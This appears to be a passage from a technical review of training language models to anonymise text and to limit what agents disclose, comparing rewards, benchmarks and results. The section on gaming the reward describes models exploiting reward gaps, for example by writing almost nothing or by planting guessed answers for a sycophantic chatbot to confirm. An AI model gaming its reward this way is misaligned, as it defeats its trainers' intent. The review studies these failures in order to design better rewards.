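On 525 synthetic Reddit conversations, the local loop cut a strong attacker's success rate from 44.4% to 19.5%, and its rewrites scored 0.73 for usefulness. Adding the arbitrator raised usefulness to 0.88, with a slightly higher attack success rate of 21.3%. On 885 posts about health, the arbitrator improved usefulness and also reduced the attacker's success rate from 15.9% to 11.4%. The arbitrator also helped when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a far larger model, ran the loop, so over-editing isn't only a weakness of small models.

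The arbitrator is cautious. In a check by human annotators, the Llama arbitrator accepted 95% of the real leaks as leaks, but only 58% of what it accepted was real. Adding an arbitrator also roughly doubled the running time, to more than three minutes per conversation on a high-end graphics card with a limit of ten rounds. That might be acceptable for preparing a dataset, but not for a message that somebody is waiting to send.

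Duan and colleagues also tested SEAL and got much worse results than Kim and colleagues reported. Its rewrites of the synthetic conversations scored only 0.46 for usefulness. Duan and colleagues argue that a model trained on several rounds of editing learns to keep removing details but doesn't learn when to stop.

This is plausible because, under SEAL's pair rule, every SFT rewriting example ends in a more private text, so none shows a text being left alone. But the model may instead have transferred badly, since Kim and colleagues tested on new people from the same synthetic dataset they had trained on, while Duan and colleagues used other datasets. Adding examples in which the correct output is identical to the input would be an easy way to find out, and would probably help either way.

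Being too cautious about what counts as a leak can leave identifying details in the text. Duan and colleagues trained another small model on rewrites by a teacher that had to answer "unknown" whenever it couldn't reasonably infer a trait. Usefulness rose to 0.97, but the attacker succeeded 29.4% of the time.

### Learning the instruction instead

Examples can also improve a model's instructions without changing the model. *Adaptive Text Anonymization* (Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues, 2026) starts with a bare instruction to turn a text into an anonymized text. A local model follows it on a few examples, and an evaluator scores the results for privacy and usefulness. The local model then reads the results and scores and proposes a revised instruction. If the revision does better on the same examples, the method tests it on a separate validation set and keeps it unless another instruction beats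 it on both measures. In a later phase, the feedback also explains what went wrong. Each task needs 111 examples for training and another 111 for validation.

The researchers tried five tasks, each with its own measures. The table shows the privacy score and then the usefulness score for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. Higher scores are better for both.

| Text | Privacy measure | Usefulness measure | Bare instruction | Learned instruction |
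|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Attacker can't name the person in three guesses | Occupation still recognizable | 64.0 / 100 | 65.5 / 100 |
| Synthetic Reddit posts | Attacker can't guess the trait | Words in common with the original | 12.6 / 92.4 | 22.5 / 94.4 |
| Court judgments | Share of identifying details masked | Similarity in meaning | 36.2 / 54.0 | 92.3 / 56.2 |
| Chatbot prompts | Share of personal details removed | Quality of the chatbot's answer | 82.3 / 72.1 | 98.0 / 79.3 |
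| Medical cases | Change in writing style | Correct diagnosis | 3.5 / 58.6 | 24.6 / 45.9 |

The gains are largest for court judgments and chatbot prompts, where the goal is to remove details that annotators have already identified. A learned instruction did much less against an attacker that infers traits, which still succeeded more than three-quarters of the time on the Reddit posts. The adversarial loop running on GPT-5 scored 64.0 for privacy on those posts, but its usefulness score fell to 57.6.

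The medical result shows how closely the learned instruction reflects the scores used to train it. The privacy score rewarded changes in writing style, so the instruction calls for text "unrecognizable in style from the original". It also includes a requirement to keep every fact the diagnosis depends on, but the share of correct diagnoses still fell by almost 13 points. A rewrite could also score well on style and still describe a patient any colleague would recognize.

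An example from Loiseau and colleagues shows how a better instruction can remove more identifying detail. In the original text, the captain of the England football team laments missing a penalty against France in a World Cup quarter-final. With the bare instruction, the output reads "captain of the [NATIONAL TEAM] squad" but keeps the missed penalty and the quarter-final, which leaves few candidates. With the improved instruction, the output describes a team captain who missed a crucial shot in the knockout round of a championship.

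Learned instructions are easy to read, store and correct. A single run produces several of varying strictness, and users can choose one for each purpose. With fine-tuning, each level of strictness would normally need its own version of the model. But an instruction that works for one model may not work for another. Given the phrase "uni days", which reveals that the writer is at university, Qwen, with its learned instruction, wrote "weekdays". Two other models, each with its own learned instruction, wrote "school days" and "academic days", and the attacker still guessed the writer's education.

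The method also isn't fully local, because the researchers used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, for some of the scoring. A trainer who copied their set-up would have to send example texts to that model.

### What the examples leave out

Kim and colleagues trained on a dataset called SynthPAI. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024) built it for *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* because researchers can't easily publish real people's posts with their traits attached. GPT-4 generated profiles of 300 fictional people, each with an age, sex, income, location, birthplace, education, occupation and relationship status. Language models then wrote 7,823 comments as these people in 103 Reddit-style discussions. GPT-4 marked which traits each comment revealed, and a person checked the labels.

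Forty people asked to tell SynthPAI's comments from real Reddit comments were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the models that wrote the comments were told to hint at their traits without stating them, whereas real people often just give their age or town. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) adds that SynthPAI's users post less than real Reddit users and write much shorter posts. Training only on SynthPAI gives a model many examples of subtle clues but few messages like the doctor's, which states nearly everything outright.

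The eight traits also limit what the model learns to hide. They don't include health or religion, and a rewrite that makes a job title vaguer but keeps "the only" in front of it can still count as well stripped, though the phrase may help identify the person. Yukhymenko and colleagues suggest adding more traits and languages.

A more basic problem for this kind of training is that a forum comment has no task to complete, so SEAL can measure usefulness only by how closely a rewrite resembles the original. That score rewards keeping a mention of the doctor's job as much as a mention of her country. Zhou and colleagues' search tests the answer itself, so its results could supply better targets for SFT and replace SEAL's similarity score when ranking rewrites for DPO.

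A student model also learns to miss the clues its teacher misses. In SEAL's training data, a trait counts as hidden once GPT-4o fails to guess it. The small model learns to hide traits from GPT-4o, and Kim and colleagues then tested it against GPT-4, a closely related model. Both are now far behind the best models, which could probably find clues that neither noticed. A trainer can rerun the loop with a stronger attacker, but the student will still learn only from rewrites that its teacher produced. *GRASP* (2026) starts from a similar set of distilled examples and adds reinforcement learning, in which the student tries out its own rewrites.

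## Rewarding privacy and usefulness together

A model that learns only from examples rarely does much better than whoever wrote them. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own attempts, so the model can find rewrites its teacher never produced. It can also find rewrites that score well without doing what the trainer wanted, so most of the difficulty is in designing the score, called the reward.

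### AgentStealth's weighted sum

Shao, Pu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentStealth*, trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in three stages. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, first ran the loop of attacks and edits on synthetic Reddit-style posts, keeping notes on why some edits had worked where earlier ones failed. The small model then learned from the results by SFT, both to rewrite texts and to guess traits. In the last stage, GRPO scored its rewrites with this reward:

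> reward = 0.5 × (1 if the attacker guesses wrong, otherwise 0) + 0.5 × similarity to the original

The attacker is the small model itself, as it was after SFT. Similarity is an average of BLEU and two versions of ROUGE, which measure how many words and phrases two texts share.

Similarity lies between 0 and 1, so a rewrite that hides the trait from the attacker scores at least 0.5 and one that doesn't scores at most 0.5. Similarity therefore matters only when both rewrites being compared hide the trait or neither does. This probably happens often, because AgentStealth compares just two rewrites at a time. If both reveal the trait, training reinforces the one that changed fewer words, when it should encourage the model to change more.

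The reward also ignores partial progress. In one example from the first stage, the writer mentions travelling with "my husband". The editor changed this to "a partner" and then to "others", and the attacker's certainty about the writer's relationship status fell from 5 to 4 to 2 on a five-point scale. After the first edit, the attacker's first guess was still "married", so the reward would have given that edit no credit for privacy.

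The table shows results for the small model on 200 test texts. Utility combines the word-overlap scores with DeepSeek-V3's rating of how well the text kept its meaning.

| Method | Traits guessed wrongly | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 50.4% | 0.92 |
| Earlier adversarial loop | 56.7% | 0.74 |
| New loop, no training | 52.5% | 0.80 |
| New loop and reinforcement learning | 53.2% | 0.86 |
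| New loop and SFT | 62.6% | 0.78 |
| New loop, SFT and reinforcement learning | 63.7% | 0.79 |

Almost all of the improvement in privacy came from SFT. Reinforcement learning added 1.1 points, which could easily be chance with 200 texts. Without SFT, reinforcement learning raised utility and barely changed privacy, as one would expect if the model were learning from ties to leave texts unchanged. Training also lasted only 200 steps, so these results are weak evidence of what a better reward could do.

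### What GRASP's reward counts

*GRASP*, published in August 2026, starts from a Llama model of the same size and SEAL's training examples, and replaces SEAL's DPO stage with GRPO. A frozen copy of the model after SFT acts as both attacker and judge, so training needs no outside model. The privacy score has two parts:

> *r*ₚ = 0.7 × (1 − *k*/*n*) + 0.3 × (1 − *c*)

Here *n* is the number of traits to hide, *k* is the number for which the attacker makes a confident guess, and *c* is its average confidence in those guesses. If it makes no confident guess, *r*ₚ is 1. The utility score *r*ᵤ is the average of three ratings between 0 and 1, for readability, for preserved meaning and for not inventing anything. The full reward is:

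> *R* = 0.9 × *r*ₚ + 0.1 × *r*ᵤ, if *r*ᵤ is at least 0.55 and the rewrite has between half and twice as many words as the original
>
> *R* = −1 otherwise

These weights heavily favour privacy. With eight traits, hiding one more adds 0.079 to the reward if the attacker's average confidence stays the same, while raising utility from the floor of 0.55 to a perfect 1 adds only 0.045. The model therefore gains reward by hiding another trait even if utility drops from 1 to the floor, so the floor is almost the only thing that keeps the text useful.

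The minimum score is also easier to meet than it looks. A rewrite that reads perfectly and invents nothing but preserves none of the original meaning averages 0.67, which is enough to pass.

### One group of four rewrites

Suppose the model writes four versions of the doctor's message and all eight traits count. The guesses, confidence and utility in the table are invented, and the rewards follow from GRASP's settings.

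| Rewrite | Confident guesses | Average confidence | Utility | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.66 | +0.67 |
| B | 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.58 | +0.56 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.54 | +0.50 |
| D | Any number | Any value | 0.50 | −1 | −1.73 |

For A, the privacy score is 0.7 × (1 − 2/8) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.6), or 0.645. The reward is 0.9 × 0.645 + 0.1 × 0.8, which rounds to 0.66. B hides the same number of traits but leaves the attacker more confident in its guesses. C is the closest to the original but exposes twice as many traits as A. D falls below the utility floor, so its privacy score doesn't count.

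GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far the rewrite is above or below the rest of its group:

> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean here is 0.195 and the standard deviation is 0.69, so A's advantage is (0.66 − 0.195) / 0.69, or about 0.67. Training makes every token in A, B and C more likely and every token in D less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can change a token's probability. A separate penalty keeps the model close to the frozen copy, so it still writes fluently.

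C leaves half of the traits exposed, yet training reinforces it almost as much as A, because D's low score reduces the group's mean and increases its standard deviation. If the group had contained only A, B and C, their advantages would have been +1.34, −0.28 and −1.06, and training would have discouraged C. When a group includes a failed rewrite, the model mostly learns to stay within the limits. It learns the finer differences between rewrites from groups in which all of them pass.

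GRASP actually uses groups of eight, which gives it more rewrites to compare. It trained on 5,000 prompts, or about 40,000 rewrites.

### How a model can game the reward

Training reinforces whatever scores well, so any gap between the reward and the trainer's intention becomes a shortcut. To test the parts of the reward, the researchers retrained the model with one thing changed at a time. Each version then rewrote its own output for three rounds, and a stronger model, GLM-5, acted as attacker and judge. Before any rewriting, GLM-5 guessed 62.0% of traits on the main test set and 78.1% on a harder one. These are the results after the third round:

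| Version | Main set: traits guessed | Main set: utility | Hard set: traits guessed | Hard set: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.8% | 0.905 | 56.4% | 0.917 |
| Full GRASP | 23.4% | 0.730 | 37.7% | 0.773 |
| No confidence term | 64.3% | 0.991 | 77.3% | 0.996 |
| Penalty for correct guesses only | 25.2% | 0.753 | 39.5% | 0.779 |
| No utility floor | 21.5% | 0.650 | 31.3% | 0.677 |
| No attacker feedback to the editor | 23.9% | 0.693 | 35.6% | 0.717 |
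| 2,000 training prompts | 25.3% | 0.749 | 38.2% | 0.789 |
| Groups of four | 33.3% | 0.870 | 50.6% | 0.888 |

Without the confidence term, the model stopped hiding anything during reinforcement learning, undoing what SFT had taught it. If the reward only counts exposed traits, many rewrites in a group tie on privacy. Their ranking then depends on utility, which is highest for unchanged text. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it turns even tiny differences in utility into full-sized advantages. The confidence term breaks most of these ties by rewarding rewrites that make the attacker less confident.

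A model can avoid revealing identifying details by writing almost nothing. The GRASP researchers saw the model do this and added the length limits to stop it, but they don't report a test without the limits. Huang and colleagues measured a similar failure in their rewriter. When they stopped rewarding it for keeping needed details, the share of general requests that leaked an unneeded detail fell from 8.0% to 3.3%, but the share of needed details it kept on medical questions also fell, from 71.0% to 29.9%.

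GRASP's lower limit on length also rules out some good rewrites. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user writes 48 words about a father's schizophrenia, being out of work and using up savings, and asks how to bring up the father's condition with a partner. Their model reduced this to a clear 15-word question. GRASP's reward would give that question −1 because it is less than half as long as the original. Huang and colleagues set no minimum length. They give −1 to an empty rewrite and rely on the reward for needed details to prevent nearly empty ones.

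The utility floor is supposed to stop the model from giving up more meaning for privacy with each round, but the evidence that it works is mixed. On the main set, utility fell about as much with the floor (from 0.892 after one round to 0.730 after three) as without it (from 0.815 to 0.650). One round without the floor also beat two rounds with it on both privacy (27.2% of traits guessed, against 28.1%) and utility (0.815, against 0.804). On the hard set, the floor helped. Three rounds with it gave almost the same privacy as two without it, with higher utility (0.773, against 0.730).

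A likely reason for the weak effect is that GRASP trains on single rounds. The floor limits how much utility one rewrite can lose, but the losses add up when the model keeps rewriting its own output. Duan and colleagues suggest tracking the utility lost for each point of privacy gained. By that measure, GRASP's first round on the hard set lost 0.36 points of utility for each point taken off the attacker's accuracy, and its third round lost 1.25.

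AgentStealth's reward penalizes only correct guesses by the attacker. A model can avoid the penalty by keeping a revealing clue and rewording it just enough to mislead the weak attacker used in training, but a stronger attacker may still guess correctly from it. GRASP therefore penalizes any confident guess, right or wrong. This also removes the incentive to plant false clues, which IncogniText does deliberately.

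The reasoning is sound, but the measured benefit is small. The paper's summary reports that 43.0% of traits were guessed on the hard set when the reward counted only correct guesses, against 37.7% for full GRASP, but this compares two rounds of one version with three rounds of the other. After three rounds each, the difference is 1.8 points on both test sets. After two rounds each, the simpler reward was slightly ahead on the hard set.

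Penalizing wrong guesses also has a drawback. Small attacker models often report imaginary leaks, which Duan and colleagues call ghost leaks. GRASP uses a small attacker and treats its false alarms like real leaks, so the rewriter learns to delete harmless words. A trainer could use an arbitrator like RLAA's to check each guess before it counts toward the reward, but this would slow training.

### Results against SEAL and larger models

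The researchers tested GRASP on the same kinds of text as SEAL, with 723 comments in the main set and 500 texts in the hard set. Each method ran for several rounds. The "overall" score is the percentage drop in the attacker's accuracy minus the percentage loss of utility, written as a fraction. Gemini, Claude and Qwen3 ran the adversarial loop without special training.

| Method | Main: traits guessed | Main: utility | Main: overall | Hard: traits guessed | Hard: utility | Hard: overall |
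|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 45.4% | 0.940 | 0.207 | 51.7% | 0.927 | 0.265 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.7% | 0.876 | 0.284 | 46.5% | 0.896 | 0.301 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 36.5% | 0.880 | 0.292 | 45.4% | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| SEAL, best overall round | 26.2% | 0.791 | 0.368 | 42.0% | 0.804 | 0.266 |
| GRASP, best overall round | 26.0% | 0.815 | 0.396 | 37.9% | 0.780 | 0.294 |
| SEAL, most private round | 24.4% | 0.698 | 0.304 | 36.9% | 0.727 | 0.254 |
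| GRASP, most private round | 19.5% | 0.683 | 0.368 | 33.2% | 0.706 | 0.281 |

GRASP hid the most on both sets. On the hard set, its overall score only tied with those of Gemini and Claude, which removed less and preserved more. Which is better depends on how much a user values meaning, because in the overall score, a 10% loss of utility cancels out a 10% drop in the attacker's accuracy. The Gemini and Claude models are small commercial models from 2025, far behind today's best, though the paper calls them "frontier" models.

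Two other judges, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, rescored the rewrites by SEAL and GRASP. GRASP's best round scored higher overall than SEAL's with all three judges on both sets. With Qwen3, GRASP scored 0.400 against 0.342 on the main set and 0.346 against 0.300 on the hard set. With GPT-OSS, it scored 0.319 against 0.291 on the main set and 0.357 against 0.299 on the hard set. Across six rounds, GRASP was ahead in 33 of 36 comparisons, so its lead doesn't depend on a single judge. The judges' estimates of how much utility was lost did differ. After two rounds on the main set, GRASP's utility score was 0.815 with GLM-5 and 0.704 with GPT-OSS.

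All three judges scored the same rewrites, so their agreement can't show that the result would hold in another run. The ablation tests give some reason to doubt that it would, because the full version of GRASP had a best overall score of 0.353 on the main set with GLM-5 as judge, lower than SEAL's 0.368. On the hard set, GRASP's scores in the ablation tests closely match those in the comparison with SEAL, so its advantage is better supported there.

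Some traits became no harder to guess. On the main set, GLM-5 correctly guessed the place of birth from 32.1% of the original texts, 50.0% of GRASP's rewrites and 7.1% of SEAL's. GRASP's scores for this trait over five rounds were 37.5%, 50%, 12.5%, 50% and 50%. All are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on as few as eight texts, and the increase could be chance. GRASP's run on the main set may therefore have covered fewer texts than the others, which might explain the conflicting overall scores.

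Income was hard to hide with every method. On the main set, GLM-5 guessed it correctly from 56.1% of the originals and from 60.7% of the rewrites in GRASP's best overall round. On the hard set, no method reduced the share of correct guesses below 45%. Income is grouped into a few broad bands, so an attacker can often guess the right one without much evidence.

GRASP's most serious drawback is the loss of meaning. On the main set, its score for preserved meaning was 0.609 in its best overall round and 0.421 in its most private one, against about 0.75 for Gemini and Claude. On the hard set, the scores for those rounds were 0.483 and 0.360. Readability stayed at 0.98 or higher on the main set, which kept the average up despite the loss of meaning.

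The researchers estimate that running the model locally costs about 1% as much as using GPT-4o. One rewrite takes 0.64 seconds, but a full round, in which the model also attacks its own rewrite, takes 13.8 seconds. Two rounds would delay sending a message by almost half a minute.

### Resemblance is a poor measure of usefulness

One of the test comments reads "rent eats up most of my paycheck these days", and the model has to hide that the writer has a low income. After four rounds, GRASP produces "It can be expensive to pay for a place to live." The researchers present this as a success because the clue is gone and the sentence is natural. That may be fair for a passing remark on a forum, but if the writer wanted a chatbot's help with a budget, the new sentence wouldn't tell the chatbot what the problem is. Claude's version, "housing costs take up a significant portion of my expenses these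 days", reveals more but still describes the problem.

GRASP's utility score, like SEAL's, is calculated the same way whatever the text is for. In the doctor's case, a model trained on its reward would learn to remove the country, which the answer depends on. Suppose a rewrite has hidden everything except "Norway", and the attacker guesses her location with a confidence of 0.9. Deleting "Norway" would add 0.32 to the privacy part of the reward, while the rewrite could lose at most 0.045 in utility without falling below the floor. The privacy gain is about four times as large as for hiding an earlier trait, because hiding the last exposed trait also adds the whole confidence term.

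Other evidence shows that resemblance to the original text does not reliably predict usefulness. In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) used Presidio and several language models to strip identifying details from texts in eight datasets, then tested whether a trained classifier could still label the texts correctly. With Gemini 1.5 Flash's edits, accuracy on film reviews fell only from 95.2% to 94.8%. On hate speech, the score fell from 83.0 to 41.6, probably because language models avoid repeating abusive wording.

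The researchers also measured how closely common similarity scores correlated with success at each task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. ROUGE averaged 0.58 and BERTScore 0.56. Both tracked success well on short medical texts (0.84 and 0.87) but hardly at all on hate speech (0.10 and 0.01).

This is direct evidence against AgentStealth's reward, which uses BLEU and ROUGE, and weaker evidence against GRASP's, whose judge is a language model that rates meaning and can recognise a good paraphrase. But even a judge that rated resemblance perfectly would not measure whether the rewritten text keeps what the task needs.

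Resemblance to the original text is easy to measure, works for any text and needs no information about the reader. For a forum comment with no task attached, preserving what the writer said may be the best available goal. Rewarding resemblance is also common. *RL-Finetuned LLMs for Privacy-Preserving Synthetic Rewriting* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses GRPO with a reward for keeping the meaning while removing personal details and changing the writing style. Using the same reward for prompts is a problem because a prompt's wording doesn't matter as long as the answer is good.

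### What a task-based reward would measure

A task-based reward would give the stripped message to the model that has to act on it and score the result. Hui, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-R1*, come close to this. Their system splits a message into sentences and sends each one to either a trusted local model or a more powerful remote one. Its reward is:

> reward = (1 if the final answer is good enough, otherwise 0) − 5 × (share of personal details sent to the remote model)²

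An answer is good enough if a judge finds it at least as good as the remote model's answer to the full message. Squaring the share keeps the penalty fairly small for small disclosures and makes it very large for large ones. If a message has three personal details and the remote model needs one of them, sending that one brings a penalty of 0.56 and leaves a reward of 0.44. Sending two raises the penalty to 2.22, which no answer can offset.

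This system's weakness is that it sorts whole sentences instead of rewriting them. The doctor's age, job, town and country are all in one sentence, so the remote model would get all of them or none.

Huang and colleagues do train a rewriter, with a reward based on labels for each detail:

> *R* = −1 if any unneeded detail survives or the rewrite is empty
>
> *R* = (share of needed details kept)^α × length factor otherwise

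The exponent α is between 0 and 1, so the first few details kept add the most to the reward, which gives the model something to learn from early in training. The length factor drops below 1 only if the rewrite is longer than a target length. A rewrite gets credit for keeping "Norway", but its whole reward is zero if it keeps "paediatric cardiologist".

The tests measured the accuracy of answers as well as the removal of identifying details. The remote model, GPT-4o, received only the stripped question, and a local Llama model combined its reply with the original question to write the final answer. On medical exam questions, this setup got 66.7% right. Llama alone got 60.7%, and GPT-4o got 79.5% when given the full question. Sending stripped questions therefore achieved about a third of GPT-4o's gain over Llama alone.

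The reward still checks whether the needed details survive in the same or similar wording, rather than checking the answer. If the labels listed the doctor's two dates as needed, "fifteen months into a three-year lease" might earn no credit for them, although it answers her question just as well.

A trainer could fix this by combining GRASP's method with the test from Zhou and colleagues' search. A rewrite would have to produce an answer as good as the answer to the original message, instead of meeting a minimum for resemblance. The privacy score would count only what the attacker can infer beyond what the task needs. If the attacker guessed "Norway" from the rent question, the score would not change, but guessing "Elvesund" would count as a leak. The trainer could also drop the length limits, because an empty message would not produce a good enough answer.

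With GRASP's settings, this would take 40,000 extra answers and as many judgements, and more if each answer had to be repeated to reduce noise. A pass-or-fail test would also bring back the problem of ties, so a graded score for the answer would probably work better.

The rewriter could also learn new shortcuts, such as putting its own guess at the answer into the question. It might ask the chatbot to confirm that the increase is illegal. If the chatbot tends to agree with users, this would score well whenever the guess was right, even if the rewriter had removed the details needed to check it. Testing the rewriter with several chatbots, and on questions where the obvious guess is wrong, would make this shortcut harder to use.

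For published text, whose future uses are unknown, a trainer could test the text on a few likely tasks and keep a resemblance score as a fallback. Agents are easier to score, since the trainer can check whether a booking or search worked with the details the agent sent.

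## Training agents to disclose only what each action requires

Agents may be easier to score, but they are harder to train. A rewriter gets one message and strips it once. An agent may be able to read somebody's email, calendar, documents and notes from earlier conversations, and each email, form or tool call it writes needs a different part of them. Suppose the doctor asks an agent with access to her accounts to deal with the rent increase:

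| Action | Recipient | Needed | Also within the agent's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the law | A search engine | "Norway" and "limits on rent increases" | Her name, address and job |
| Object to the increase | Her landlord | Her name, the address, the dates and both rents | Her age, job and salary |
| Book a call with a tenants' adviser | An online booking form | Her name, a phone number and a free hour | What she is doing in the other hours |

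Two of these actions require her name, but none requires her job, although it appears in the signature of nearly every email she sends. She also probably won't check each call before it goes out.

### How much agents give away

The AgentDAM benchmark (Zharmagambetov et al., 2025) tests whether web agents use personal information only when a task needs it. Its tasks involve an online shop, Reddit and the code-sharing site GitLab. In *ArguShield*, Fu and Fu (2026) ran 123 of these tasks with an unprotected agent. The agent completed 96.7% of the tasks but disclosed at least one detail without authorization in 79.7% of them.

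CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests models that remember facts about a user. Each simulated user has about 150 stored facts and needs messages written for 49 situations, such as explaining an employment gap to a potential employer. A fact that belongs in one message may be private in another. GPT-5 had disclosed 0.1% of facts where it shouldn't have after one task, and 9.6% after 40. Repeating the same prompts raised the share to 25.1%, because the model disclosed different facts each time.

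A low error rate per message is not very reassuring. If an agent leaks in 1% of its messages, and the leaks are independent, it has about a one-in-three chance of leaking at least once in 40 messages.

Newer models leak too. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial models on 200 invented scenarios, with two of the six, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also judging the results. GPT-5.5 leaked least, in 23.3% of scenarios, though it was partly judging itself. In one scenario, while asking a foundation for $12,500 towards a health fair, it disclosed that the organization had $5,423.15 in its current account. Telling the agent to consider the relationship between sender and recipient cut GPT-5.5's leaks to 14.5%. The same instruction cut Claude Opus 4.7's leaks from 34.1% to 22.8%, but the share of its messages that left out something relevant rose from 10.8% to 16.5%.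 The test included only scenarios in which other models had leaked, so these rates overstate how often agents leak in ordinary use.

### Scoring a message against a list

A trainer can attach two lists to each task, one of details the message should include and one of details it should leave out. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, uses this approach in a method named CI-RL. The model first reasons about which details suit the context (the "CI" stands for contextual integrity) and then writes its message. The training data are 729 synthetic examples. GRPO reinforces the messages that score best on this reward:

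> reward = (share of the allowed details present) − (share of the disallowed details present)

Suppose four details are allowed in the letter to the landlord (the doctor's name, her address, the dates and the rents) and two are not (her age and her job). A letter with all four allowed details and her age scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A letter with only two allowed details and no disallowed ones scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. Both letters get the same reward, although the first leaks her age and the second may be too vague to act on.

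A program checks for the details by searching for their exact text. This is fast and takes little compute, but a letter that calls her "a heart doctor for children" is not penalized for disclosing "paediatric cardiologist". Tamber and colleagues also found that 37 of the 729 examples both reward and penalize the same text, such as "250 attendees" in a hotel booking. About a tenth of the disallowed entries are four characters or shorter, such as "john" or "202", and could match unrelated text.

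Even so, the training works to some extent on other tasks. Lan reports substantial reductions in leakage on PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark in which an agent has already read private material and must take a final action, such as sending an email. *It Takes Two* (2026), which describes a rival method, also applies CI-RL to seven small models. Leakage on PrivacyLens fell by 1.6 to 11.2 percentage points for six of them and rose by 2.4 points for the seventh.

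Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *PrivAct*, use a much stricter reward, under which a message can score above zero only if it leaks nothing. With one of the paper's settings, and with exponents of 2 and ½ chosen here for illustration, the reward is:

> reward = 0.3 + 0.7 × *H*², if nothing leaks
>
> reward = −min(√*L* + *H*², 1), if anything leaks

Here *H* is a judge's rating of helpfulness from 0 to 1, and *L* is the share of the sensitive details that leaked. If a message leaks one detail out of four, √*L* is 0.5. With that leak, an unhelpful message (*H* = 0.2) scores −0.54 and a helpful one (*H* = 0.8) scores −1. Without a leak, the same two levels of helpfulness score 0.33 and 0.75. Because helpfulness lowers the score of a message that leaks, the model can't raise its score by leaking a little to write a better message.

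The reward applies to the last step of a chain in which one model drafts a message, a second checks it and a third revises it. Each model writes several versions of its output, so the versions form a tree. The value of an intermediate version is the average reward of all the final messages produced from it. Versions valued above a threshold become the preferred examples for DPO, and those below it become the rejected ones. The checker therefore learns from how its comments affected the final message.

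On PrivacyLens, with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, 11.4% of the trained system's messages leaked private information, compared with 23.7% for a chain of prompted models that extracted details, classified them as private or public and then wrote the message. This was the largest gap in leakage that Cheng and colleagues found. Helpfulness was about the same (86.3% for the trained system and 86.9% for the chain). In one arrangement of the models, training cut the share of messages that leaked from 8.8% to 4.2%, but 27.3% of the test cases still leaked at least once in ten attempts.

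A rule with no tolerance for leaks depends heavily on correct labels. PrivAct takes its lists of sensitive details from PrivacyLens, where an early-2024 Mistral model extracted them. Tamber and colleagues describe a case where a user asks the agent to email a fertility clinic the details it needs for a consultation. The list marks the dates she is free, her questions for the doctor and her partner's relevant medical history as sensitive. PrivAct's reward would therefore give a negative score to an email that did what she asked and a positive score to a polite email that included none of these details.

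### Two teachers from one model

SELFCI, the method in *It Takes Two*, gives the model feedback on every token, because a single score for a whole message doesn't identify which words were wrong. It also separates feedback about sharing information from feedback about withholding it.

It uses CI-RL's examples. The model first explains why each allowed detail should be in the message and why each disallowed one should stay out. The same model then acts as two teachers. One reads the task together with the reasons for sharing, and the other reads it together with the reasons for withholding. The student, which is also the same model, reads the task without either set of reasons and writes a message. At each token, training compares the student's probabilities with those of both teachers:

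> loss = λ × KL(student ‖ sharing teacher) + (1 − λ) × KL(student ‖ withholding teacher)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and λ sets how much each teacher counts. If the teachers are fixed, minimizing this loss is the same as copying a single combined teacher that gives each token a probability proportional to:

> (sharing teacher's probability)^λ × (withholding teacher's probability)^(1 − λ)

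Because the formula multiplies the probabilities, a word does well only if both teachers accept it. Suppose the letter to the landlord begins "As a" and the model must choose the next word. With invented probabilities and λ at its usual value of 0.5, the result is:

| Next word | Sharing teacher | Withholding teacher | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| tenant | 60% | 60% | 77% |
| cardiologist | 38% | 2% | 11% |
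| person | 2% | 38% | 11% |

Averaging the two teachers' probabilities would leave "tenant" at 60% and give the other words 20% each. Training towards the withholding teacher alone makes the model drop details the task needs, and training towards the sharing teacher alone makes it leak details it should withhold.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. The first three columns of figures come from held-out CI-RL examples:

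| Training | Withheld what it should | Included what it should | Did both | Leaked on PrivacyLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 75.3% | 26.0% | 41.0% |
| CI-RL | 41.1% | 67.7% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| SELFCI | 82.2% | 69.3% | 57.3% | 32.5% |

SELFCI's advantage over CI-RL is sometimes smaller. With Llama-3.1-8B, CI-RL did both in 64.4% of cases and SELFCI in 66.3%. On PrivacyLens, SELFCI leaked less than CI-RL with all seven models, but by less than half a point with three of them.

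The explanations seem to matter. When the researchers gave the teachers lists of details without explaining how each one bears on the task, the share of cases in which Qwen3-4B did both fell from 57.3% to 45.2%.

After 48 tasks on CIMemories, Qwen3-4B-Instruct without further training had at some point disclosed about 26% of the facts it should have kept private, compared with about 21% for the CI-RL version and less than 5% for the SELFCI version. But this comparison counts only violations, so a model that shared less of everything would also do well.

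SELFCI still inherits the contradictions in CI-RL's lists. The researchers also scored only final responses, not tool calls, written reasoning or updates to the agent's memory. For the doctor's agent, that would leave the search and the booking form unscored.

### Asking people what counts as a leak

PrivacyAlign replaces lists written by models with human judgements. Three large open models generated 1,350 scenarios, each with a user, an instruction, a series of tool results and a few stored memories. The private details are mixed with ordinary material such as email signatures and calendar invitations. The pipeline kept only scenarios in which an agent leaked private details. For each one, it selected two candidate messages, at least one of which all three models labelled as a leak.

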